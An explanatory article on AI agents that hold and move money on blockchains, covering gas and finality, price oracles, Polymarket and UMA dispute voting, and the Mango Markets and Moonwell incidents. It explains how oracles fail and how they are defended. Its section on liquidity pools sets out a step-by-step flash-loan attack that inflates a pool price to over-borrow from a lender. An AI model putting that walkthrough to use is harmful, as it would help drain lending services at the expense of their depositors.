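# AI agents that transact on blockchains: oracles, manipulation and oversight

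## What an agent needs in order to act on a blockchain

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, or another policy learned by training, to choose actions and carries them out through tools. On a blockchain, an agent can use those tools to hold money, lend it, borrow against it or trade it, and to call other programs that do the same. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 x AI Agents*, a survey since revised with data from 2026, counted 530,266 registrations under ERC-8004, a standard that gives agents an identity on a blockchain. They also counted 432,913 payments on one network, Base, through x402, a protocol by which software pays for web services. They describe the economic throughput as limited, and a registration does not show that an agent is active or that it works without a person. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from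 the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), judge that meaningful integration of AI and blockchains is still at a very early stage.

### The shared record and its accounts

A blockchain is a record that many computers, called nodes, keep in common, with no bank or company holding the authoritative copy. Allen and colleagues compare it to a bulletin board on which messages, in this case transactions, can only accumulate. The nodes run a consensus protocol to agree on the order of the transactions, and each node then applies the same rules to them in that order. All the nodes therefore arrive at the same shared state, which consists of the balance of every account and the stored data of every program on the chain.

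The ethereum.org page *Ethereum accounts* describes two kinds of account on Ethereum, the most popular blockchain for running programs. A person or a piece of software controls one kind, the externally owned account, with a private key, which is a secret number used to sign transactions. The coins stay on the shared record and the owner holds only the key, so anyone who has the key controls the money. A wallet is an application for using an account, although people often use the word for the account itself.

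The other kind of account belongs to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs exactly as written. A contract can hold and send money, but it has no private key. Its code alone determines where the money goes, and nobody can alter that code after deployment. A contract runs only when a transaction calls it, and every transaction begins with an externally owned account. If a borrower's collateral falls below the required level overnight, the lending contract does nothing until someone sends it a transaction.

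### Transactions, fees and finality

A transaction is a signed instruction to change the shared state. It includes a recipient, an amount of ether (ETH, Ethereum's own currency), a serial number and the maximum fee the sender will pay, according to the ethereum.org page *Transactions*. If the recipient is a contract, the transaction also specifies which of the contract's functions to run and the inputs for it, such as "repay" and an amount.

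Every validator, a node that has put up a deposit of ether to help build and approve blocks of transactions, has to repeat every computation. Ethereum therefore charges for computation in units called gas. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units. If the base fee is 190 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH) and the sender adds a tip of 10 gwei, the fee is:

(190 + 10) × 21,000 = 4,200,000 gwei = 0.0042 ETH

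The network destroys the base fee, here 0.00399 ETH, and the validator keeps the tip of 0.00021 ETH. If a call to a contract runs out of gas before it finishes, the network undoes the call's effects, but the sender still pays. Reading the state from outside is free, so an agent can check its balance as often as it needs to.

A signed transaction waits in a public pool, where other traders can see it, until a validator includes it in a block. Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds. The network could, in principle, still replace a block for some minutes after it is added, until the block reaches finality. Ben Edgington, who coordinates work on making finality faster, explains that it takes two rounds of voting by the validators, each 32 slots long, so the minimum is 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. The average transaction waits half a round more, for a total of 960 seconds, or 16 minutes.

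Some services act before a transaction is final. Circle, the company behind the dollar token USDC, offers two kinds of transfer between chains. One waits for finality, and the faster one waits for only two blocks, about 20 seconds. Circle charges a fee for the faster transfer and limits the total amount in transit, because it could lose money if a block is replaced.

Reversing a transaction after finality would cost attackers at least a third of all the ether that validators have deposited, almost 13 million ETH by Edgington's figure. People can still undo a transaction by agreeing to change the software. In 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million worth of ether from The DAO, an investment fund, and Ethereum's community adopted a new version of the software to take the money back. A user who sends money to the wrong address is unlikely to get the same treatment.

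### Why a contract cannot fetch a web page

Nodes can agree on the blockchain's state only if they all compute the same result from the same inputs. The ethereum.org page *Oracles* gives the example of a contract that uses the current exchange rate between ETH and the dollar. If each node fetched the rate from a website, one node might run the contract and get 3 while another got 7, because the rate had changed between the two requests. The nodes could then not agree on the state. A node that joined a year later and replayed the old transactions would get a different rate again, or find that the website no longer existed.

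An oracle is a service that delivers data from outside a blockchain to a smart contract. It removes the disagreement by fetching the value and writing it into a contract's storage with an ordinary transaction, so that every node reads the same stored number. Such a service can be organised in several ways, but Allen and colleagues point out that any oracle can at best guarantee that a figure came from a particular source. If the source is wrong, the contract will act on the wrong figure.

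The same requirement keeps language models out of contracts. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so two nodes running the same prompt could get different answers. An operator can turn off the randomness, but computation on a chain can be several orders of magnitude more expensive than in the cloud, according to Allen and colleagues. A large model needs a great deal of computation, so in practice it runs off the chain.

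### A loan secured by 100 ETH

Suppose that a user has deposited 100 ETH in a lending contract and borrowed $180,000 in a stablecoin, a token meant to hold its value at one dollar. (The figures are invented.) The contract allows a debt of up to 80% of the value of the deposit. Above that limit anyone may liquidate the loan, that is, pay off some of the debt and take ETH from the deposit at a discount. With an ETH price of P dollars, liquidation becomes possible when:

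180,000 > 0.8 × 100 × P, which means P < 2,250

The user has put an agent in charge of the loan and given it $20,000 in spare stablecoin. The agent's mandate, meaning the goals and limits the user sets, is to keep the loan open, avoid liquidation and sell ETH only as a last resort. The agent reads the ETH price and must decide whether to borrow, repay or sell.

At an ETH price of $3,000, the debt is 60% of the deposit and the user can borrow more. Borrowing another $20,000 would raise the liquidation price to $2,500. If ETH falls to $2,400, the debt reaches 75% of the deposit, and repaying $20,000 would lower the liquidation price to $2,000. Selling ETH to pay down the debt would also help, but the user would miss any later recovery on the coins sold. Doing nothing is free and may be best if the price recovers.

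In this example, the agent reads a price to make its choice, and the lending contract reads another from its own oracle to determine whether liquidation is allowed. If the agent's source reports $2,400 while the contract's oracle reports $2,200, the loan can already be liquidated without the agent knowing.

### How an agent chooses

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) traces the usual design of a language-model agent to ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with action. The program around the model first assembles a text containing the mandate, a description of the available tools and any recent data. The model continues this text with some reasoning, the name of a tool and the inputs for it. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

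For the loan, the model might call a price service on the first pass and get back $2,400. On the second, it reads the outstanding debt from the lending contract. On the third, it works out that the debt is at 75% and calls the repayment tool with $20,000, and on the fourth it reads the receipt and stops. The model only produces text. The surrounding software turns the repayment call into a signed transaction, whether or not the reasoning before it was sound. Algithami also notes that such models can give different outputs for identical inputs, so the same price and debt might lead to a repayment on one run and no action on the next.

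A learned policy of the kind that reinforcement learning produces works differently. It is a function from an observed state to an action:

a = π(s)

Here s might be a short list of numbers (the price, the debt and the current fee level), and a might be one of a few permitted moves, such as "repay $5,000" or "wait". Training runs the function many times in an environment, usually a simulated market, and adjusts it to increase its total numerical reward. For the loan, the designer might reward each day the loan stays open and subtract any liquidation losses. The user's goal is then expressed in the reward, which the designer fixed before the agent made its first real trade, so a user cannot change it by typing a new sentence, as one can with a language model. The policy also cannot use a news report about the lending contract unless its designer found a way to express the report as a number.

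### Two ways to connect a model to a chain

In the first arrangement, the agent runs on a server outside the chain and has a wallet. It reads what it needs from the web and the shared state, decides what to do, and sends a transaction signed with its private key. Validators treat this like any other transaction. They check the signature, the balance and the rules of the contract it calls, but not the agent's reasoning. Algithami finds that some agents only read and analyse, some draft transactions for a person to approve, and others sign by themselves.

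In the second arrangement, a smart contract holds the loan and calls a model through an oracle. Someone has to start the process with a transaction, because the contract cannot start on its own. The contract then publishes a request, and an oracle node picks it up, runs the model on the current data and sends the answer back in a second transaction. If the answer is "repay", the contract's code transfers the money to the lender without a private key.

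An agent that signs freely with its own key can act on a bad answer in any way the account allows, and anyone who steals the key has the same power. A contract can instead restrict the model to a short list of answers, such as repaying up to $20,000 of a loan or waiting, which limits the harm from a wrong answer. But the list is hard to improve once the contract is in use, and on most chains everyone can read it, including traders who would profit from knowing at what price the contract will act on the loan.

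Allen and colleagues divide what AI can add to smart contracts into sensing, execution and decision-making. Sensing means turning material such as a news report or an inspection report into data that a contract can use. By execution they mean the running of models and tools that a chain could not run itself, and by decision-making the choice of what to do. The division suits an agent with a wallet as well, if execution includes the signing and sending of transactions. At each step the user has to trust someone:

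| Step | Agent with a wallet | Contract that calls a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The sources of the data, and the operator of the server that collects them | The sources of the data, and the oracle nodes that fetch and relay them |
| Decision-making | The developer of the model, and whoever wrote its instructions | The same people, and the author of the contract, who chose the question and the permitted answers |
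| Execution | The operator, who could swap the model for another, and everyone with access to the private key | The oracle nodes, which run the model and return its answer |

Two of these forms of trust are easy to confuse: trust that the program ran correctly and trust that it reflects what the user intended. The first requires that the right model ran on the right data and that its answer reached the chain. Allen and colleagues write this condition as Output = Program(Input), and it can be checked technically. But a program can meet it and still act against the user's intent, for example by borrowing more after the model runs correctly on an accurate price of $2,400.

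### A web request and a transaction

Algithami argues that a blockchain is much more dangerous for an agent to use than the web services it already calls, and compares a transaction with a request to a weather service. The agent can repeat the weather request because it changes nothing, while a transaction is permanent once it is final. A web service typically issues an access key that covers only certain functions and can be cancelled, whereas a private key gives full control of an account to anyone who has it. A failed weather request leaves the agent with bad information, but a failed transaction can lose the money for good.

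Reading a blockchain is as harmless as reading a weather service. Sending a transaction is more like using a web request to instruct a bank to pay someone. A bank, however, can hold a suspicious payment, ask the customer about it, and sometimes recover the money. On a public blockchain, no one can do this unless somebody has built that role into a contract or wallet beforehand.

If the loan agent puts a wrong address into its $20,000 payment, the network will still process the payment, since the signature is valid. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the money if someone contacts it in time. Otherwise, whoever holds the key to that address controls the money, and the agent has no spare cash left to lower the loan's liquidation price of $2,250.

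## How oracles bring outside data to a contract

The lending contract in the example allows liquidation when the ETH price, which it gets from an oracle, falls below $2,250. If one company ran the oracle, a mistake or break-in at that company could cause every loan on the contract to be liquidated at once. A common remedy is a committee of nodes run by separate operators, which look up the price independently and publish one combined figure.

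### A committee of seven nodes

Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Signals and Spoils*, describe how this works at Chainlink, the oracle network that supplies prices to Aave, a large lending service:

1. Each node fetches the price from outside sources, such as exchanges and data aggregators.
2. Each node signs its report and sends it to one node that acts as the transmitter.
3. The transmitter gathers the reports and sends them to the blockchain in one transaction.
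4. A contract on the chain stores the median of the reports and publishes the individual reports in its log.

The signatures stop the transmitter from forging other nodes' reports. On the day that Sevim and Torres studied, a typical update on Ethereum contained about twenty reports, compared with about ten on Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, three cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum.

The median is the middle report once all of them are in order of size. Suppose that a committee has seven nodes and ETH trades at about $2,400. An attacker who wants to liquidate the loan controls two of the nodes and has them report $1,000. In order, the reports are:

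1,000, 1,000, 2,398, **2,399**, 2,400, 2,401, 2,402

The median of the seven reports is the fourth, $2,399, so the loan is safe. The average would be $14,000 / 7 = $2,000, low enough to trigger liquidation. Reporting $1 instead of $1,000 would lower the average further but would not change the median.

An attacker who controls three nodes can push the median down to $2,398, the lowest honest report. An attacker who controls four can set the median, in this case to $1,000. In general, a committee of 2f + 1 nodes can include f dishonest nodes and still publish a figure within the range of the honest reports.

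That rule assumes that every report arrives. If two honest nodes are offline and the transmitter goes ahead with five reports, three false ones are enough to set the price. Allen and colleagues give an example of a stricter assumption in such designs, that less than a third of the committee is malicious. In a committee of seven, that allows at most two malicious nodes, which cannot control the median even when two honest reports are missing.

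A median can also be wrong when every node is honest. Sevim and Torres found that separate Chainlink committees use largely identical market data at nearly the same time. If four of the seven nodes rely on one aggregator and it shows a wrong price, all four will sign that price. The number of nodes is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent sources. Someone may also distort a source's price on purpose, for example by trading heavily in a small liquidity pool, so some oracles average prices over time.

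A median isn't useful for a yes-or-no question, but a committee can require a minimum number of matching answers. Beniiche (2020), in *A Study of Blockchain Oracles*, gives the example of five out of seven. He also notes that asking several parties means paying each one a fee and waiting until enough of them have answered.

### How a price becomes stale

Every update costs gas, so a committee does not publish every market movement. A Chainlink feed updates when the price has moved from the last published value by more than a set percentage, called the deviation threshold, or when a maximum time, called the heartbeat, has passed since the last update.

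Aave uses the published price to express the liquidation limit as a health factor. For a loan like the one in the example, this is:

H = (amount of collateral × oracle price × liquidation threshold) / debt

Liquidation becomes possible when H falls below 1. Suppose the feed for the example loan has a deviation threshold of 0.5% and a heartbeat of one hour, and it last published $2,255. Then H = (100 × 2,255 × 0.8) / 180,000 = 1.002. If ETH falls to $2,245 on the exchanges, the 0.44% change is too small to trigger an update. Nobody can liquidate the loan yet, even though it has passed its limit at the market price. At $2,243 the change reaches 0.53%, the committee publishes the new price, and H drops to 0.997.

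The delay can also hurt the borrower. If ETH then recovers to $2,252, the loan is back within its limit at the market price. But the recovery is only 0.4%, so the feed still shows $2,243 and liquidation remains possible until the next update.

The heartbeat limits the age of a price only while the committee is working. If its nodes fail, or a crowded network delays their transactions, the old price stays in storage. A contract keeps using that price unless its code checks the time of the last update and rejects a price that is too old.

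*A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) measured such delays for Pyth, another oracle network. It compared Pyth's prices for Bitcoin, ETH and SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency) with those on the exchange OKX at 164,002 moments. The median age of a Pyth price was two seconds, but about 21% were at least five seconds old. Older prices tended to be further from the OKX price, although the correlation was modest, at about 0.28. OKX is only one market, so a gap between the two prices does not prove that Pyth's was wrong.

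Committees also update at different times on different chains. Sevim and Torres collected data for 10 October 2025, which they describe as the largest day of crypto liquidations on record in dollar terms. The Chainlink feeds in their sample updated about 390 times each on Optimism and 44 times each on Ethereum, though the feeds sampled on the two chains cover different sets of assets. An update on Optimism helped predict the next updates on Arbitrum and Base.

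Some liquidators send their transactions before a price update appears, hoping they will run directly after it. Sevim and Torres attribute 831 liquidations to this method, 39% of the successful liquidations on Arbitrum, Base and Optimism that day. The share may well be lower in a calm market. Still, an agent that waits for the feed to show a dangerous price before it repays may find a liquidator's transaction already in the same block.

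### Answers that stand unless someone objects

Prediction markets need a way to determine whether an event happened, because they sell shares that typically pay $1 if it does and nothing if it does not. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) describes two early proposals from 2014. One left every outcome to a vote on the blockchain, and the other left it to trusted arbiters. Polymarket, now one of the largest prediction markets, uses a separate service called UMA, which holds a vote only if someone disputes a proposed answer.

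UMA is an optimistic oracle, which means it accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a fixed period of between two hours and two days. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, which was $750 on Polymarket in March 2025, according to CoinDesk (2025). *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged, so most questions cost very little to settle.

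A challenger also puts up a bond, and the side that turns out to be wrong loses its money. Suppose that a trader would gain G dollars from a false answer but lose a bond of B dollars if someone challenges it. If q is the probability that nobody does, proposing the false answer is profitable when:

qG > (1 − q)B, which means q > B / (G + B)

With $100,000 to gain and a $750 bond to lose, the trader breaks even with only a 0.7% chance that nobody will notice, so the bond alone is a weak deterrent in a large market. Traders who have bet on the other outcome are better protection because they have a strong reason to watch.

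If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, and those with more tokens have more voting power. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so nobody can copy another holder's vote. The process takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters on the losing side pay a penalty.

The penalty encourages people to vote with the majority. That leads to the right answer if most voters expect the others to be truthful. But if one holder has enough tokens to swing the result, smaller holders can avoid the penalty by voting with that holder. Sealed votes do not prevent this, since the holders debate each case beforehand in an online chat room.

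### Buying or concentrating the vote

An attacker can try to buy enough tokens to decide the vote. UMA's designers intended this to cost more than anyone could gain from a false answer. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* casts doubt on whether an attack would cost that much. All UMA tokens together were worth $95 million at the time, while traders had exchanged $242 million in a single market about whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit.

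These two figures are not directly comparable. Traders can exchange the same shares many times, so nobody could have won close to $242 million. But an attacker would need to buy only a large enough share of the tokens used to vote, not every token. The ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, around 30% of the average turnout. The attacker could also sell the tokens afterwards, although probably for less if the attack had damaged confidence in UMA.

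A disputed case from March 2025 was a $7 million bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk reported that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two sides had not reached an official agreement. The market then resolved as "yes", and many users suspected that a large holder of UMA tokens was responsible. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* puts one actor's share of the voting power at 25%.

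A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so others must also have voted "yes", whether they believed it or wanted to avoid the penalty. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* reports that an account had accumulated more than 1.3 million tokens to attack a Ukraine-themed market, but that nobody appeared to have made much money. There is thus stronger evidence that the answer was wrong than that the attack was profitable.

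A Wall Street Journal report from May 2026, published in India by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, analysed a year of votes on these disputes. In most of them, the ten largest wallets had more than half the votes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, which the rules do not forbid.

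A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. One voter who regularly bet on disputed markets defended the practice, arguing that people without money at stake spend five minutes at most on a question, while traders have a reason to research it. That may be true, but traders also have a reason to vote for whichever answer pays them, and the Journal's figures don't show which motive drove the votes. Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, and on rare occasions it has overruled the token holders' decisions.

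Some disputes would arise even with disinterested voters. Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of Bitcoin, sold 32 coins between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May, with more than $60 million in trading. Crypto Valley Journal reports that two proposed answers of "no" were each challenged before the question went to a vote. Better data about the sale would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed over whether the sale also had to be publicly confirmed before the deadline.

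A similar dispute arose over a peace deal between the United States and Iran. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that the two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities.

Polymarket plans to let its markets take answers from UMA, Chainlink or other sources for new markets, tentatively from 2 November 2026, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). Researchers have proposed that language models judge the evidence before a dispute reaches human voters.

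### Proving where a web page came from

A committee can look up a public price, but it cannot log in to a borrower's bank account. Suppose a lender offers a better rate to anyone with more than $20,000 in the bank. Alice could send a screenshot of her balance, but screenshots are easy to fake. Her secure connection to the bank's website does not give her any better proof.

Nearly all websites protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. When Alice opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank's server agree on a secret session key. The server then sends each message with a short tag computed from the message and the key. Alice's browser repeats the computation to check that nobody changed the message on the way. She can be confident that it came from the bank, because only she and the bank have the key and she did not write the message herself.

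The lender cannot draw the same conclusion, because Alice also has the key. She could write a page showing a balance of $2 million and compute a valid tag for it. The bank could prevent this by signing its pages with a key that only it holds. Allen and colleagues mention a modified protocol, TLS-N, that adds such signatures, but every website would have to adopt it. They also describe three designs that require no changes to websites.

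**Town Crier** uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can attest to which program it ran. Alice gives the program her encrypted password and the statement she wants to prove. The program logs in to the bank, reads her balance and returns only whether it exceeds $20,000, with an attestation from the hardware. The session key stays inside the TEE, so Alice cannot use it to forge a page. The lender has to trust the processor's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the processor, and TEEs have had serious weaknesses.

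**DECO** avoids special hardware by splitting the session key between Alice and an oracle node. The two use a cryptographic method called two-party computation to act as a single browser without seeing each other's part of the key. Alice gets the rest of the key only after she has received the bank's encrypted reply and committed to it, which prevents her from swapping it for another. She can then decrypt the page and give the node a zero-knowledge proof that the balance exceeds $20,000, without revealing the balance. If Alice and the node colluded, however, they could combine their parts of the key early and forge the page.

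**A proxy design** is simpler and faster. Alice connects to the bank through the oracle node, which passes on the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. Alice holds the whole key, but she cannot change the node's copy, and she proves her statement about that copy. The weakness is that an attacker who diverts internet traffic between the node and the bank could pose as the bank and feed the node false messages. Allen and colleagues therefore prefer the two-party design when the stakes are high. They consider a TEE the only practical choice for large computations on private data, such as running an AI model.

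With DECO and the proxy design, the proof convinces the node that took part in the connection. A lending contract that acts on the node's report still relies on that node, or a committee of such nodes, to report honestly what it verified. All three designs are in commercial or public use. Chainlink offers products based on Town Crier and DECO, and the Ethereum Foundation maintains TLSNotary, a version of the two-party design.

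### Authentic data can be false

*Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) reviews work that separates three properties of outside data. Data has authenticity if it came from the stated source, integrity if nobody altered it on the way, and truthfulness if the provider did not supply false information. The designs above address the first two. If Alice's bank has mistakenly credited her with someone else's $50,000, each design will correctly prove that the bank's website shows the money.

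Provable, a company that attaches authenticity proofs to its data, may free users from having to trust it to relay the data correctly. Users still depend on the website the data comes from, on the hardware or other technology behind the proof, and on whoever chose that website as the source. Descriptions of such products can obscure this dependence. Beniiche, for example, writes that Provable's approach "elegantly solves the oracle problem" because users no longer have to trust the company.

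A committee can discard a wrong price from one exchange by comparing prices from several, even if no exchange signs its data. A proof of origin would show that the wrong price was on the exchange's website but would not correct it. The two methods can be combined if each node attaches a proof to its report. Neither would have settled the dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin, because both sides relied on the same authentic filing.

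### What an agent can check for itself

An agent outside the chain can read the lending contract's price feed, a website or both. To read the feed it needs a node, because the stored price is part of the blockchain's state. Its operator can run one or use a node provider, a company that answers questions about the blockchain for others. The choice affects how much the agent can verify:

| What the agent reads | What it can check | What it has to trust |
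|---|---|---|
| The feed, through its own node | The stored price, its age and the individual reports behind it | The oracle nodes and their sources |
| The feed, through a node provider | The same, if the provider supplies a proof that the price belongs to a block the agent has confirmed elsewhere | The oracle nodes and their sources, and without such a proof also the provider |
| A website | That the price came from this website and nobody changed it on the way | The website's accuracy, and that the contract's oracle will report a similar price |

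For the loan agent, the exchange price suggests what the feed will show next. When the feed stood at $2,255 and ETH traded at $2,245, an agent that read only the feed would have seen a loan still within its limit. An agent that read both prices could have repaid some of the debt before the feed updated, while one that read only the exchange price might have sold ETH at once, mistakenly believing the loan could already be liquidated.

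The sources also differ in what the user can check afterwards. If the agent sold ETH because of a price on a website, the user has to trust the operator about what the website showed, because an ordinary TLS connection gives the operator no way to prove it to anyone else. The feed's price at the time of the sale remains on the blockchain, where anyone can look it up.

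## How prices are manipulated and what that does to an agent

A lending contract does not need a committee of oracle nodes if it reads the price from a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and calculates a price from the ratio of its balances. The pool is on the same blockchain, so all the blockchain's nodes see the same balances and nobody has to report the price. But every trade with the pool changes its price, so a trader with enough money can push it far from the price on other markets.

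### The price in a pool

In a constant-product pool, a common design, every trade must leave the product of the two balances unchanged. For a pool with x ETH and y USDC, ignoring fees, the rule is:

x × y = k

A trader who pays in Δy USDC therefore receives an amount Δx of ETH for which (x − Δx) × (y + Δy) = k. Solving for Δx gives:

Δx = x × Δy / (y + Δy)

In a very small trade, y + Δy is almost the same as y, so each ETH costs Δy / Δx ≈ y / x. The ratio y / x is the pool's quoted price.

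Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so the price of ETH is $2,000. A trader who spends 500,000 USDC receives 1,000 × 500,000 / 2,500,000 = 200 ETH. The pool then holds 800 ETH and 2,500,000 USDC, and the price rises to $3,125. In general, a purchase multiplies the price by (1 + Δy / y)², where y is the pool's USDC balance before the purchase and Δy is the USDC spent. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would raise the price by only about 5%.

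Now suppose that a lending contract values ETH at this pool's price. It lets users take out new loans of up to 75% of their deposit, which leaves some room below the 80% at which liquidation begins. An attacker deposits 100 ETH, worth $200,000 on every other market. Before the purchase, the deposit supports a loan of $150,000. After it, the limit is:

0.75 × 100 × 3,125 = $234,375

The attacker takes the loan, sells the 200 ETH back to the pool for 500,000 USDC and never repays. The lender keeps a deposit worth $200,000 and loses $34,375, which is the attacker's profit.

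Abandoning the deposit pays only if the pool's price exceeds $2,000 / 0.75 = $2,667, so the 75% limit gives some protection. Reaching that price takes a purchase of about $309,000. But the profit grows with the deposit, while the cost of moving the pool stays the same. With 1,000 ETH as collateral, the attacker would gain $343,750 from the same distortion, as long as the contract had enough to lend.

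### Borrowing the money for one transaction

The attacker needs the $500,000 only briefly and can borrow it through a flash loan, a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The lender can offer it to strangers because a transaction takes effect completely or not at all. If the borrower hasn't repaid the money by the end, the network undoes every step, including the loan.

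The whole attack fits into one transaction:

1. Borrow 500,000 USDC through a flash loan.
2. Buy 200 ETH from the pool, which raises its price to $3,125.
3. Deposit 100 ETH in the lending contract and borrow $234,375.
4. Sell the 200 ETH back to the pool for 500,000 USDC.
5. Repay the flash loan and its fee.

If any step fails, the attacker loses only the gas fee. The attacker could also flash-borrow the 100 ETH for the deposit, then use part of the $234,375 to buy 100 ETH on another market and repay the loan. A contract's designer therefore cannot rely on capital requirements to make manipulation unlikely.

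### Averaging the price over time

A flash loan ends with its transaction, so it cannot pay to keep a price high until the next block. Many contracts take advantage of this by using a time-weighted average price, which is an average over a window such as 30 minutes. The pool keeps a running total A, to which it adds each price multiplied by the number of seconds it lasted. A contract that wants the average computes:

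average = (A now − A 30 minutes ago) / 1,800 seconds

With a block every 12 seconds, the window covers 150 blocks. If one of them has the distorted price and the others have the normal one, the average is:

(149 × 2,000 + 3,125) / 150 = $2,007.50

At this price, 100 ETH supports a loan of only $150,562.50. If the pool records its price once per block, the flash-loan attack does not yield even that much, because the attacker sells the ETH back before the block ends.

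To move the average, an attacker has to leave the price distorted between blocks. Other traders can then sell ETH to the pool at up to $3,125. Once they have brought the price back to $2,000, the attacker has 200 ETH that cost $500,000 and are worth $400,000. The attacker would have to repeat this for 89 blocks, or almost 18 minutes, to lift the average above $2,667, and would lose up to $8.9 million.

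One block with an extreme price can have the same effect on an arithmetic average. If the price were $102,000 for one block, the average would reach $2,667. Pushing the price that high would take a purchase of about $12.3 million, though, and other traders would collect most of the money. Some pools use a geometric average instead, which the same block would raise to only about $2,053.

An average responds slowly when the price really changes. If ETH falls from $2,400 to $1,700 and stays there, the average is still $2,283 five minutes later. The deposit behind the example loan of $180,000 is now worth $170,000, but nobody can liquidate the loan until the average drops below $2,250, more than six minutes after the fall. Someone could also buy ETH for $1,700 immediately after the fall, deposit it and borrow almost $1,800 against each coin, an opportunity much like the one the average was supposed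 to remove.

An average also offers little protection if the pool is small. With 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC in the pool, the 89-block attack would cost at most $89,000, and that is if other traders keep pushing the price back. If they don't notice the distortion or have none of the token to sell, the attacker can hold the price up for much less.

### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on Solana with its own token, MNGO. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO and then withdrew about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies from the service. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that he traded with himself and used MNGO perpetuals as collateral. A perpetual is a contract with no end date whose value follows a token's price.

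Eisenberg used two accounts on Mango, one of which sold perpetuals to the other. He then bought MNGO on outside exchanges where Mango's oracle got its prices. As the price rose, the account that had bought the perpetuals showed a large gain. Mango counted the gain as collateral, and he borrowed against it.

MNGO's price rose by more than 1,000% in about 20 minutes. If it climbed steadily to eleven times its starting price, a 30-minute average at the end of the climb would still have been more than four times the starting price. Better proof of where the prices came from would not have helped either, because MNGO really was trading at those prices.

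Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". Mango Labs sued him for $47 million, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*, and his lawyers answered that a vote by the token holders who governed Mango had already settled the matter. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to Blockworks' *Crypto trader convicted in $110M Mango Markets fraud trial*.

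On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated Eisenberg's two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Prosecutors then had to decide whether to retry him on the commodities charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

One problem was venue, the requirement that a trial take place somewhere connected to the crime. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the government relied on two links to the New York district. Manhattan staff of a vendor for one of the exchanges had helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge found that neither was an essential part of the conduct behind the charges.

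The wire fraud charge also required a false statement. Subramanian noted that Mango had no terms of service and that prosecutors had not shown that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. He also rejected the argument that Eisenberg had misrepresented his collateral, because the platform valued it automatically.

The ruling does not mean that everything a contract's code permits is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not consider Mango's rules relevant to trades on other platforms and judged those trades by their effect on the wider market.

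Prosecutors have appealed. In a brief filed on 22 December, they argue that the word "borrow" implies that the borrower intends to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a minimum health ratio. They also compare Mango's code to the programs that banks use to approve loans, and note that people could pause the platform, as they did in response to Eisenberg's trades.

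### Moonwell, February 2026

A price can also be badly wrong without anyone manipulating it. Moonwell, a lending service on Base and Optimism, accepts cbETH as collateral. This token represents ETH deposited with validators, plus the rewards it has earned, and one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH in February 2026. Its dollar price is therefore:

1.12 ETH per cbETH × about $1,964 per ETH = about $2,200

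On 15 February, a change to Moonwell's oracle settings left out the second number, and the contract began to value cbETH at $1.12. Rekt's anonymous account, *Moonwell*, reports that liquidators started in the same block, repaying about a dollar of debt for each $2,200 token, while other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price.

Four minutes after the change, Moonwell's risk manager cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing, but this did not stop the liquidations. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could bypass them.

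Rekt puts Moonwell's bad debt, the loans that borrowers have left unpaid, at $1.78 million across eleven assets. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, puts the net loss of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. That is the value of the cbETH they lost minus the debt that liquidators repaid for them.

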